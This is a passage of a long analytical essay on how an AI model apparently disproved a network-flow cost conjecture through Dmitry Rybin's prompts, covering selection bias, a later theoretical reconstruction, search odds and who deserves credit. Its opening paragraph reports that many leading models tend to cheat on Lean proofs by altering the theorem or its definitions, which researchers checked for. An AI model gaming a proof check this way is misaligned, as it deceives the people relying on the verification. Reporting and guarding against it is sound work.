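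Arnal and colleagues ran little risk of accepting a false proof when they told models that they had not worked hard enough, because Lean would reject it. They write that many leading models tend to cheat, so they also moved each finished proof into a clean copy of the task to make sure that the model had not altered the theorem or its definitions. Rybin's safeguard was weaker but sufficient, because anyone can check eight routings by hand. The same four prompts would have been much riskier if they had produced a forty-page proof and he had had no proof assistant to check it.

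### The conversations nobody publishes

Rybin published his conversation because it succeeded. People who sent similar prompts about other conjectures and got no proof or counterexample had little reason to post their conversations, and without those nobody can work out how often the method succeeds.

If 300 people each press a model to solve a different open problem, and each has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 percent. The prompts of someone who succeeds will look like a method that works, even though 99 percent of the people who follow it will fail.

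There is also a selection effect within a conversation. A user stops when the answer arrives, so the last prompt always seems to be the one that worked. If the model had found the network in the second round, readers might now credit the phrase "complete unconditional counterexample" instead of the demand for no more partial results.

Bloom, quoted by The Decoder, said that AI companies also select their results, attacking many open problems at once and reporting only the successes. A few weeks later, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

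A list of problems fixed in advance reduces this bias, because the unsolved ones remain visible. OpenAI tried a model on such a list, the First Proof problems, during the model's training. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, James R. Lee estimates that the model solved two problems at first and at least three more as training went on. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy, much as Rybin asked his model to continue. But the model was also improving between attempts, so the later successes cannot be credited to the retries alone.

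The Lean benchmark is an example of a full record because it includes failed runs. Arnal and colleagues tested nine models on 341 theorems, and 1,369 of the 3,069 runs failed. Those failures accounted for 62 percent of the $125,606 spent. The theorems had known proofs, so the share of failures is probably much higher for open conjectures.

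## What a later reconstruction shows about the search

How surprising the model's success was depends partly on how rare counterexamples are and whether someone could have worked towards one step by step. Ge and colleagues studied both questions. They looked for a way to derive Rybin's network in which each step follows from the last, then gave GPT-5.6 Pro their theory and asked it for more counterexamples.

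### From a tree to Rybin's network

Removing the three shortcuts from Rybin's network leaves six arcs, which form a tree with exactly one path from the source to each terminal. The cost conjecture holds on any tree because each demand can take only one path, so the fractional flow is already an unsplittable routing.

Ge and colleagues start from this tree and add choices back by giving each terminal at most one shortcut, which must start on the terminal's tree path and skip at least one arc of the spine. A shortcut to t1 can therefore start at s or u, and a shortcut to t2 or t3 can start at s, u or v.

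Every new arc ends at a terminal, so this rule prevents hybrid paths, as in Rybin's network. A terminal with a shortcut has exactly two paths, its tree path and its shortcut path.

### Why one or two shortcuts cannot suffice

Suppose that only one terminal has a shortcut, and that the fractional flow sends 30 percent of that terminal's demand along the tree path and the rest along the shortcut. There are two possible routings, which send the whole demand along either the tree path or the shortcut. Both are allowed, because only one demand moves and it adds at most D to any arc. The fractional flow is the average of the two routings, weighted 0.3 and 0.7, so at least one of them costs no more than the flow.

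With two shortcuts there are four routings. Three of them put at most one terminal on its tree path and are allowed for the same reason. Let g and h be the shares of the two demands that the fractional flow sends along the tree paths. If the fourth routing, with both terminals on their tree paths, is also allowed, then weighting the four routings by gh, g(1 − h), (1 − g)h and (1 − g)(1 − h) reproduces the flow.

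If that routing overloads an arc, the two terminals form a blocked pair. Call their demands d and e, with d at least as large as e. The overload means that

d + e > gd + he + D.

Since D is at least d, gd + he is less than e. But gd + he is at least (g + h)e, so g + h is less than 1. The three allowed routings can then have weights g, h and 1 − g − h, and their weighted average is again the flow. Whenever two terminals block each other, their shares are small enough for this average to exist, so a counterexample on this tree needs all three shortcuts.

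### One placement out of twelve

With a shortcut to every terminal, there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 ways to place the starting points. The terminals t2 and t3 occupy equivalent positions on the tree, so 12 of these placements are distinct. Ge and colleagues prove that only Rybin's placement can give a counterexample, whatever the demands, flow and costs.

The reconstruction compares the placements by which terminals change the load on each spine arc when they switch paths. In Rybin's network, both of t3's paths use s → u, so only t1 and t2 affect the load there. All three terminals affect the load on u → v, and t2 and t3 affect the load on v → w.

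In six of the other placements, t1 and t3 never affect the same spine arc, so they cannot block each other, and any blocked pair includes t2. The weights can be treated as shares of an hour. If t2 uses its tree path for its share, t1 and t3 can each use theirs in the remaining time, because the shares in a blocked pair add up to less than 1. The times for t1 and t3 may overlap. The flow is therefore an average of allowed routings.

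In the remaining five placements, all three terminals affect one arc, and t2 and t3 affect another. All three pairs can be blocked, but only if A, the total amount that the fractional flow sends along the three tree paths, is very small. The pair t1 and t2 can be blocked only on the arc that all three terminals affect, so d1 + d2 must exceed A + D, which makes A smaller than both d1 and d2. Likewise, blocking t1 and t3 requires A to be smaller than both d1 and d3. A is then smaller than every demand, so the three shares add up to less than 1 and an average exists. Averages also exist when fewer pairs are blocked.

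Rybin's placement avoids this problem because t1 and t2 meet on an arc where t3's route makes no difference. Blocking them limits only the tree flow of those two terminals, so the three shares can add up to more than 1. The proof by Ge and colleagues shows that if t3's shortcut started at s instead, no choice of numbers would make the example work.

Afrasyab's July note proves that a suitable network can enforce any pattern of conflicts in which each terminal can still travel free on its own, so a triangle of conflicts is not hard to build. But Afrasyab's symmetric version of the triangle forces a higher cost only when the permitted excess is below 3/4 of D. Rybin's spine creates the same conflicts with lighter loads on the shared arcs, and it forces a higher cost for permitted excesses up to 16/15 of D.

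The uniqueness result covers only this tree, with one shortcut per terminal. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they got the tree by working backwards from the known answer.

### Four inequalities for every counterexample

On Rybin's topology, let a, b and c be the amounts that the fractional flow sends by the free paths to t1, t2 and t3. Ge and colleagues prove that suitable costs exist if and only if four inequalities hold:

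- d1 + d2 > a + b + D
- d1 + d3 > a + b + c + D
- d2 + d3 > b + c + D
- a/d1 + b/d2 + c/d3 > 1

The first three conditions block the three pairs, each on a different spine arc, and the fourth makes the free shares add up to more than 1. Rybin's numbers satisfy all four, giving 25 > 24, 30 > 29, 25 > 24 and 16/15 > 1. The conditions are necessary because, if any pair is not blocked, the flow is again an average of allowed routings and no choice of costs gives a counterexample.

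The model's three conditions are the symmetric case of these inequalities. With d1 = d3 = 1, d2 = β ≤ 1 (so D = 1), a = c = r and b = βq, the first and third inequalities both become 1 + β > r + βq + 1, or β(1 − q) > r. The second becomes 2r + βq < 1, and the last becomes 2r + q > 1. The model's conditions therefore cover every symmetric counterexample with β at most 1.

It lost nothing by assuming that β is at most 1. Ge and colleagues prove that t2 must have the smallest demand, and that this demand must be more than half the largest. If ρ is the smallest demand divided by the largest, the remaining demand must be more than

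ρ² / (3ρ − ρ² − 1)

times the largest. This bound is never lower than 4/5, so the demands of t1 and t3 must always be within 20 percent of each other. It reaches 4/5 exactly when ρ = 2/3, the ratio the model chose. With demands of 15 and 10 at t1 and t2, for example, t3 could have any demand above 12 and up to 15. The symmetry simplified the algebra, but the counterexample did not depend on it.

### One point in 1.2 million

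Ge and colleagues use the inequalities to estimate the odds that a blind search on the right topology would find a counterexample. They scale the largest demand to 1, allow costs only on the three shortcuts, and fix the total cost of sending every demand by its paid path. Under these constraints, they calculate that about 0.0000844 percent of all possible combinations of demands, fractional flows and costs give a counterexample, or 1 in 1.2 million.

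This estimate is for a search that draws everything at random, including the costs. The model instead used the separation test, which finds suitable costs whenever they exist. Much of the rarity comes from the costs. Even with Rybin's demands and flow fixed, only about 1 in 220 random divisions of the total cost among the three paths that have costs would produce a gap.

The odds improve a great deal when the separation test handles the costs:

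| What the searcher already has | Share of random choices that work |
|---|---|
| The topology | About 1 in 1.2 million |
| The topology and a separation test | About 1 in 2,500 |
| The topology, a separation test and demands in the ratio 3:2:3 | 1 in 108 |

The first row is the estimate by Ge and colleagues, and the other two follow from their inequalities by the same kind of volume calculation.

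A search over whole numbers is also manageable. With demands of 15, 10 and 15, there are 16 × 11 × 16 = 2,816 ways to choose whole-number free flows, and four of them give counterexamples: 5, 4 and 5 (the model's choice); 4, 5 and 4; 5, 3 and 6; and 6, 3 and 5. Smaller demands, such as 9, 7 and 9, also give counterexamples. Testing every whole-number flow for every set of whole-number demands up to 9 would mean checking 157,464 cases with eight routings each, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

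So the numbers were not the main obstacle for anyone who had the topology and could write a program. The figure of 1 in 1.2 million assumes the topology is known, so it doesn't measure how hard the topology was to find. Ge and colleagues point out that seven labelled vertices allow 2^42 sets of one-way arcs, or 2^21 (about 2.1 million) if all arcs must run forwards in a fixed order. These totals overstate the difficulty of finding the topology, since they count the same network many times under different labels and include networks that earlier theorems rule out.

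The odds of 1 in 2,500 also affect how to interpret the model's negative tests in the first round. A program that tried one random set of demands and one random flow on each topology would almost certainly reject Rybin's topology if it came up.

### Giving the model the theory

Ge and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5.6 Pro could use their method. They attached a note with the theory in most runs, but for one control run they supplied only the problem, the known results and Rybin's counterexample.

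| Task | Theory supplied? | Reasoning time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers on Rybin's topology | Yes | About 25 min | Six new counterexamples |
| A different topology | Yes | About 75 min | A four-terminal network that contains Rybin's |
| A different topology, strictly defined | Yes | About 50 min | A nine-vertex network with four terminals |
| The same strict task again | Yes | No time given | A twelve-vertex network with five terminals |
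| The same strict task, as a control | No | No time given; limit of 75 min | Rybin's network with one extra vertex |
| As many starting trees as possible | Yes | About 62 min | Counterexamples from 94 tree shapes |

In the 25-minute run, the model found a shortcut that was not in the note. It set a = d1 − d2, b = 2d2 − D − 1 and c = d3 − d2, which makes each of the first three inequalities hold by exactly one unit. It then only had to find three whole-number demands that made these flows positive and satisfied the last inequality. Rybin's example fits the same formulas, with demands of 15, 10 and 15 giving free flows of 5, 4 and 5. One of the new examples, with demands of 16, 12 and 16, has a fractional cost of 92 and a cheapest allowed routing of 96. Its relative gap is about 4.3 percent, compared with 3.4 percent in Rybin's network. Another has three different demands, 17, 12 and 18.

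When Ge and colleagues asked for a "genuinely different topology", the model returned a valid network with four terminals. But deleting one terminal, and then a vertex that only passed flow along, produced Rybin's network. They then opened a new conversation and specified that no choice of three terminals could lead back to Rybin's network through deletions and the removal of such pass-through vertices.

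The model returned a nine-vertex network with demands of 13, 12, 10 and 13. Only two pairs are blocked, t1 with t4 and t3 with t4, but t1, t2 and t3 also cannot all travel free together. Any three of the four terminals include a forbidden combination, so an allowed routing can send at most two free. The free shares in the fractional flow are 3/13, 11/12, 7/10 and 2/13, which add up to 1561/780, slightly more than 2. Each paid path costs 780 for the full demand, so the fractional flow costs 1,559 and the cheapest allowed routing costs 1,560.

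The counting argument is the same as in Rybin's network, except that the limit is two free paths instead of one and there is no triangle of blocked pairs. The five-terminal network from the repeated run also has a limit of two. The model had extended the theory to a kind of conflict that Rybin's example does not contain.

### The run without the theory

In the control run, the model inserted a vertex q into Rybin's network so that the shortcuts to t1 and t2 shared an arc from s to q. It reused Rybin's demands, flows and costs and gave the extra arc a cost of zero. The gap was the same, 60 against 58.

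Ge and colleagues conclude that, without their framework, the model may find it hard to move beyond a known example. The control run is consistent with this, but it is only one run, though they refer to "basic-setting searches" in the plural. The prompts also differed in other ways. Only the runs with the theory included a hint about which kinds of conflict to look for, and only the control had a stated time limit and an instruction to use nothing but the supplied material.

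The networks are also more alike than the comparison suggests. The control's answer met the strict definition because its source has two outgoing arcs, Rybin's has three, and the permitted steps cannot add an arc at the source. The nine-vertex network meets the definition for the same reason.

Ge and colleagues discount the control's network because merging s and q produces Rybin's network. But deleting t2 from the nine-vertex network and merging s with u also produces Rybin's network. The five-terminal network is even closer to the control's, since deleting t3 and t4 and removing the pass-through vertices leaves exactly the control's network.

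The runs with the theory still did better because they produced new numbers and a new kind of conflict, but their networks do not support a sharp contrast between original topologies and a near copy.

Every run, including the control, also started with the conjecture known to be false and Rybin's example available. In July, the model had no example and all the published evidence favoured the conjecture, so the 25 minutes for six counterexamples cannot be compared with Rybin's 324 minutes for one.

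### How common counterexamples are among trees with shortcuts

The 62-minute run is the best evidence of how rare suitable topologies are. Ge and colleagues told the model to fix a tree before choosing anything else, with three to five terminals and at most twelve vertices, and to add exactly one shortcut per terminal. The model listed 10,045 arrangements of a tree and its shortcut starting points. Many of these impose the same load conditions, so the model could group them into 572 patterns and search for numbers once per pattern.

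It found counterexamples for 326 patterns, which cover 2,535 arrangements, about a quarter of the total. Those arrangements use 94 tree shapes, including the one in Rybin's network. A separate exact check of 77,584 routings found no errors. The list includes every arrangement within the stated limits, but the search for numbers was not exhaustive, so the true share could be higher than a quarter.

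Networks with three terminals have only 44 arrangements, which fall into five patterns. The only pattern that worked was the one in Rybin's network, which covers six arrangements. Someone who had decided to study trees with one shortcut per terminal would have had five cases to analyse before moving on to a fourth terminal.

This makes the model's discovery look less improbable than the figure of 1 in 1.2 million does. If earlier failures led the model to avoid hybrid paths by letting only one arc enter each intermediate vertex, it was searching in or near a family of networks where counterexamples are common.

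Ge and colleagues think that a person using their method could have found a counterexample fairly quickly. They explain that nobody did before July 2026 because a researcher who tried a few trees and failed couldn't know whether the next tree was worth trying, and could easily have taken the failures as support for the conjecture.

### Between enumeration and theory

Ge and colleagues place the model's search between blind enumeration and theory-guided construction. They judge that its search for a topology "remained much closer to brute-force exploration" but that the model became more analytical once the seven-vertex network appeared.

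The transcript supports part of this account well. The model reported thousands of computed tests, so it used computation as well as theory. It also established that equal demands can never work, and the final answer gives t2 a smaller demand than the other two terminals. This is the clearest case of an earlier result reappearing in the solution. The later theorem confirms that the symmetric inequalities are exactly right.

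The evidence on the topology is much weaker, because the step that produced the network is missing. Describing the whole search as lying between enumeration and theory would fit whether the model reached the network by a program or by an argument, so we can't tell from that description which one happened.

Even the analytical stage is not certain, because a written derivation need not follow the order of discovery. The model could have derived the inequalities and then chosen the numbers, as its answer suggests. It could also have found working numbers by computation and worked out the inequalities afterwards, since the whole-number search on this topology is small enough for a program to finish quickly.

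## What Rybin contributed and what the model did

"My role was to choose the problem, remain persistent, and verify the solution," Rybin said in HSE University's *AI Enables Researchers to Tackle More Complex and Important Problems*, an interview his former university published after the result. He said the model had constructed the network and selected the numbers, and he claimed none of the mathematics himself. He called their exchange "rather absurd".

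The public record supports most of this account. The four prompts show Rybin's choice of problem and his persistence. None of them mentions checking the counterexample, and he did not explain in the interview how he had checked it. There is little reason to doubt him, though, since checking eight routings takes a few minutes and the costs and load limit in his post were correct.

Other details in the interview are less accurate. Rybin said that he "kept insisting" on a breakthrough, but he used the word "breakthrough" only once, in the first prompt. The model worked on that prompt for 53 minutes before reporting that it had no counterexample. The interviewer, citing media reports, instead said that the model had refused at first and had taken on the problem only after several prompts, and Rybin's published answer does not correct this. The mistake exaggerates his part, because getting the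 model to work on a problem it had refused would be a larger contribution than asking it to try again.

### The work item by item

Some of the evidence for who did what comes directly from the conversation. The rest comes from the model's reports of its own calculations and Rybin's later statements, which outsiders can't check in the same way.

| Part of the work | Who did it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
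| Choosing the problem | Rybin | He named the conjecture in the first prompt |
| Deciding to look for a disproof | Rybin | The first prompt asks for a counterexample; he gave no reason |
| Supplying the definitions and load limits | The model | The typed prompts contain neither |
| Setting up the separation test | The model | Ge and colleagues describe it from the public record |
| Writing and running the searches | The model | Its own counts, 7,626 instances in the first round |
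| Proving partial results | The model | Its answers in the second and third rounds |
| Deciding to continue after three failures | Rybin | The three follow-up prompts |
| Finding the seven-vertex network | The model | Its fourth answer, which does not show how it found the network |
| Setting the demands, flows and costs | The model | Its three inequalities, with no reason given for the costs |
| Writing the proof and a checking program | The model | The files that it reportedly delivered with the answer |
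| Checking the answer before the announcement | Rybin | His statement to HSE University |
| Publishing the conversation | Rybin | The link in his post on X |

The model did all the mathematical work, unless Rybin attached a file that contained some of it. Nothing he typed describes a network. Because of the gap in the transcript, it is unclear how the model found the network, but the gap is no reason to think that Rybin supplied it.

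The follow-up prompts required less mathematical judgment than one might expect, because the model reportedly wrote each time that it had no valid counterexample, so Rybin did not have to find an error himself. He did decide the goal. By the third round the model had some partial results, including the proof that equal demands can never produce a counterexample. Rybin could have asked it to develop these into a theorem about special cases, but he kept asking for a full counterexample.

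Nearly everything we know about the model's share comes from the conversation Rybin linked to. He did not need to publish it, because the network alone disproves the conjecture. Someone who saw only the network and knew Rybin's field would probably have assumed that he had designed it, or at least guided the search closely.

### Rybin's training and earlier work

Rybin grew up in Nizhny Tagil, Russia, and studied pure mathematics at HSE University in Moscow from 2017 to 2021. His personal page, written before the result, lists a Grand First Prize at the 2019 IMC, an international mathematics competition for university students. He placed in the top five in Russia's 2016 national school olympiad according to his list of awards, or the top six according to his biography. His first preprint, in 2021, was about polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. The pyramid formed by the weighted averages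 of the allowed routings is also a polytope, but the preprint belongs to a branch of algebra far from the routing problem.

In 2021 he moved to Shenzhen for a doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He told HSE University in an interview that he had received it about a month earlier. His dissertation is on machine-learning search methods for combinatorial optimization, which means finding the best of a finite but usually enormous number of arrangements. Choosing one path for each terminal in a network is one such problem. During the doctorate he also worked on designing South Korea's 5G network and published a sole-author paper on when greedy methods, which take whichever step looks best at the moment, give the best possible answer.

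The earlier project most like the July search is *XX^T Can Be Faster*, which Rybin wrote with Yushun Zhang and his doctoral supervisor, Zhi-Quan Luo. The paper is from May 2025, according to his entry in a database of computer-science authors. It is about multiplying a matrix X by its transpose, which is X with its rows and columns swapped. The product is symmetric, so an algorithm can copy almost half of its entries instead of computing them.

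Rybin looked for algorithms that save more operations using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many options and earns a reward for good ones. He says the algorithms he found save 10 percent. Finding an algorithm like this takes a long search, but anyone can check it by multiplying out the algebra. A counterexample to the cost conjecture is also easier to check than to find.

None of the titles on his page or in the database mentions unsplittable flows. Rybin knew the neighbouring mathematics well, but he does not appear to have been a specialist in this problem. He had experience using language models for mathematics, and his page links to a blog post on how he used GPT-5 to prove a new theorem about matrix multiplication.

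### Whether the prompts needed that training

The day after the announcement, Zucker wrote that Rybin had needed "no meaningful domain knowledge" from his doctorate, although his background had probably helped him know which problem to ask about. He added that anyone with enough tokens could try the same thing on every open problem in mathematics.

This is largely right about the prompts. To write the first one, a person has to know the conjecture by name. The other three require no knowledge of networks. Checking the final answer requires knowing the definitions, but a careful reader without a mathematics degree could learn them in an afternoon.

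One sign of expertise in the first prompt is the phrase "general (non-planar)", which suggests that Rybin knew the research on planar networks. This knowledge did not visibly help the search.

Zucker also describes a case in which the person contributed even less. Matty Hempstead, a computer science graduate from Australia, gave GPT-5.6 Pro a link to a list of conjectures in graph theory. He told it to pick one that was still open and find a counterexample, wished it "good luck!!! :D", and took a nap. According to Hempstead, the model disproved a conjecture he had never heard of, which had been open for about 22 years.

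So a model can choose a problem it can solve, at least from a list. But the choice also affects how much the answer matters. Specialists had been proving special cases of the cost conjecture for more than twenty years, and Rybin told HSE University that network flow researchers, including some at MIT, wrote to him after the news came out. Hempstead's case is no evidence that a model left to itself would have picked this conjecture.

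In the interview, Rybin called choosing a problem the most important part of doctoral study and described Luo as one of the world's leading experts at it. By that standard, choosing the problem, which Rybin listed first when describing his own role, was a significant contribution.

Zucker's claim is also only about who can try, not who is likely to succeed. Training may still improve the odds by helping someone recognise which open problems might have a small counterexample, and this would not be visible in the wording of a prompt.

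### Six years with the problem

Rybin had worked on the conjecture before the published conversation, both alone and with two earlier OpenAI models, o1 and o3. He told HSE University that he came across it in 2020, in his fourth year as a student, and "immediately wanted either to prove it or disprove it". He then worked on it from time to time. Nikitas reported that Rybin had spent many weeks on the problem, which is compatible with this account if those weeks were spread over several years.

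These earlier attempts are the best evidence that the newer model made a difference. Rybin failed on the same problem with o1 and o3, then succeeded with GPT-5.6 Pro. The comparison is loose, because he has not said how long he let the older models work or what he asked them. He may have asked them for a proof rather than a counterexample.

At least some of the earlier failed attempts were also AI-assisted. This complicates the contrast Ge and colleagues draw in their abstract, where they ask why the AI-assisted search succeeded when "earlier human efforts had not".

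Rybin's years of work could have influenced the prompts in ways that their text doesn't show. He began with an open mind about whether the conjecture was true, but by July 2026 he was asking only for a counterexample. His attempts at a proof may have kept failing in the same place, or he may have reasoned that a counterexample would be much easier to check than a long proof by a language model. He did not explain the decision in the interview.

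His request in the third prompt for "deeper understanding of the problem structure" might also come from experience, since someone who has watched several searches fail has good reason to distrust another blind search. But a person could make the same request about any hard problem.

When Rybin published the result, he did not include his conversations with o1 and o3. It is unclear from the interview how many there were, or whether he also tried GPT-5.6 Pro on the conjecture in other conversations that failed. If he did, repeated attempts contributed more to the success than the single transcript suggests.

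ChatGPT also has an optional memory feature that can bring details from a user's earlier conversations into a new one. We don't know whether Rybin had it on, or whether it would have affected this model. If it carried over notes from his earlier work, the model could have started with some of his ideas even without an attached file.

Rybin has some interest in crediting the model with all the mathematics. He told HSE University that he and friends were building a "$100 million start-up" to discover new algorithms with AI, and that researchers should use AI on much harder problems. His description still agrees with the prompts, which anyone can read.

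### Who gets the credit

In his post on X, Rybin linked to the chat "where this was found" but did not say who had found it. Two other people who announced AI-found counterexamples that week, both quoted by Zucker, were more direct. Hempstead wrote, "I cracked it by asking ChatGPT". Levent Alpöge, who announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, thanked one friend "for asking about it" and Claude Fable, which he jokingly also called a friend, "for working during the world cup final". Alpöge's version is the most informative of the three because he credited the question and the work separately.

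The newspapers disagreed as well. The headlines in Nikitas and PCWPlus.hu credit ChatGPT and don't mention Rybin. The PCWPlus.hu article justifies this by noting that Rybin did not guide the model through a detailed mathematical derivation.

Russian headlines attributed the result to the mathematician. Life.ru wrote that a man from Nizhny Tagil had disproved the conjecture "with ChatGPT", and that the model had helped him find the solution. *Российский математик опроверг существовавшую 30 лет гипотезу благодаря ChatGPT*, a report in the Moscow newspaper Вечерняя Москва, credits a Russian mathematician who succeeded "thanks to ChatGPT". One headline gives his home town and the other his nationality, so the wording probably reflects local interest more than any judgment about who did the work.

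Zucker sees the smallest role for humans. He argues that software could easily take over the prompting in all these cases, and he ends by asking what value humans will eventually contribute. He concedes that, for now, "a person still has to point the model at the problem". Hempstead's example weakens even that concession, because he pointed the model only at a list.

Ge and colleagues credit the model for its stamina as well as its mathematics. They also propose a general division of labour in which AI works quickly through cases and variations while people identify the important patterns and turn them into principles.

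That is a fair description of their own project, in which they developed the theory and the model used it to produce new examples, but not of Rybin's conversation. In that conversation, the model both ran through the cases and generalized from them, ruling out equal demands and reducing the choice of numbers to three inequalities. Rybin asked for a clear strategy but did not contribute one. Even in the later project, the division of work was not strict, because the model derived a formula for new examples, and that formula was not in the note it had received.

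### Attribution in later papers

Bérczi and colleagues write that Rybin disproved the conjecture "assisted by AI". They similarly credit another recent disproof to Muffatti "with the help of AI". They do not name the AI in either case.

Ramos and colleagues accurately describe the counterexample as "announced by Dmitry Rybin in July 2026", but they credit him only with making the result public and leave open who found it.

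Ge and colleagues write in their abstract that Rybin announced a counterexample "found through an interaction with ChatGPT". In their conclusion, they call it "Rybin's ChatGPT-generated seven-vertex counterexample", which attributes the construction to the model.

"ChatGPT-generated" is the best description of the network on the public evidence. "Assisted by AI" suggests that a mathematician did the main work and used a model for part of it, and nothing in the conversation shows Rybin doing that. The phrase would be fairer if he had supplied a file with substantial ideas. Bérczi and colleagues mention the disproof only in passing, so they may not have meant the wording as a careful judgment about authorship.

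The bibliographies name only Rybin, which is natural because he wrote the post and can answer for it. Ge and colleagues note in their entry that the post comes with a public ChatGPT transcript. Ramos and colleagues list only Rybin's name, a title, "post on X" and the date, so a reader would have to open the post to learn that a model was involved.
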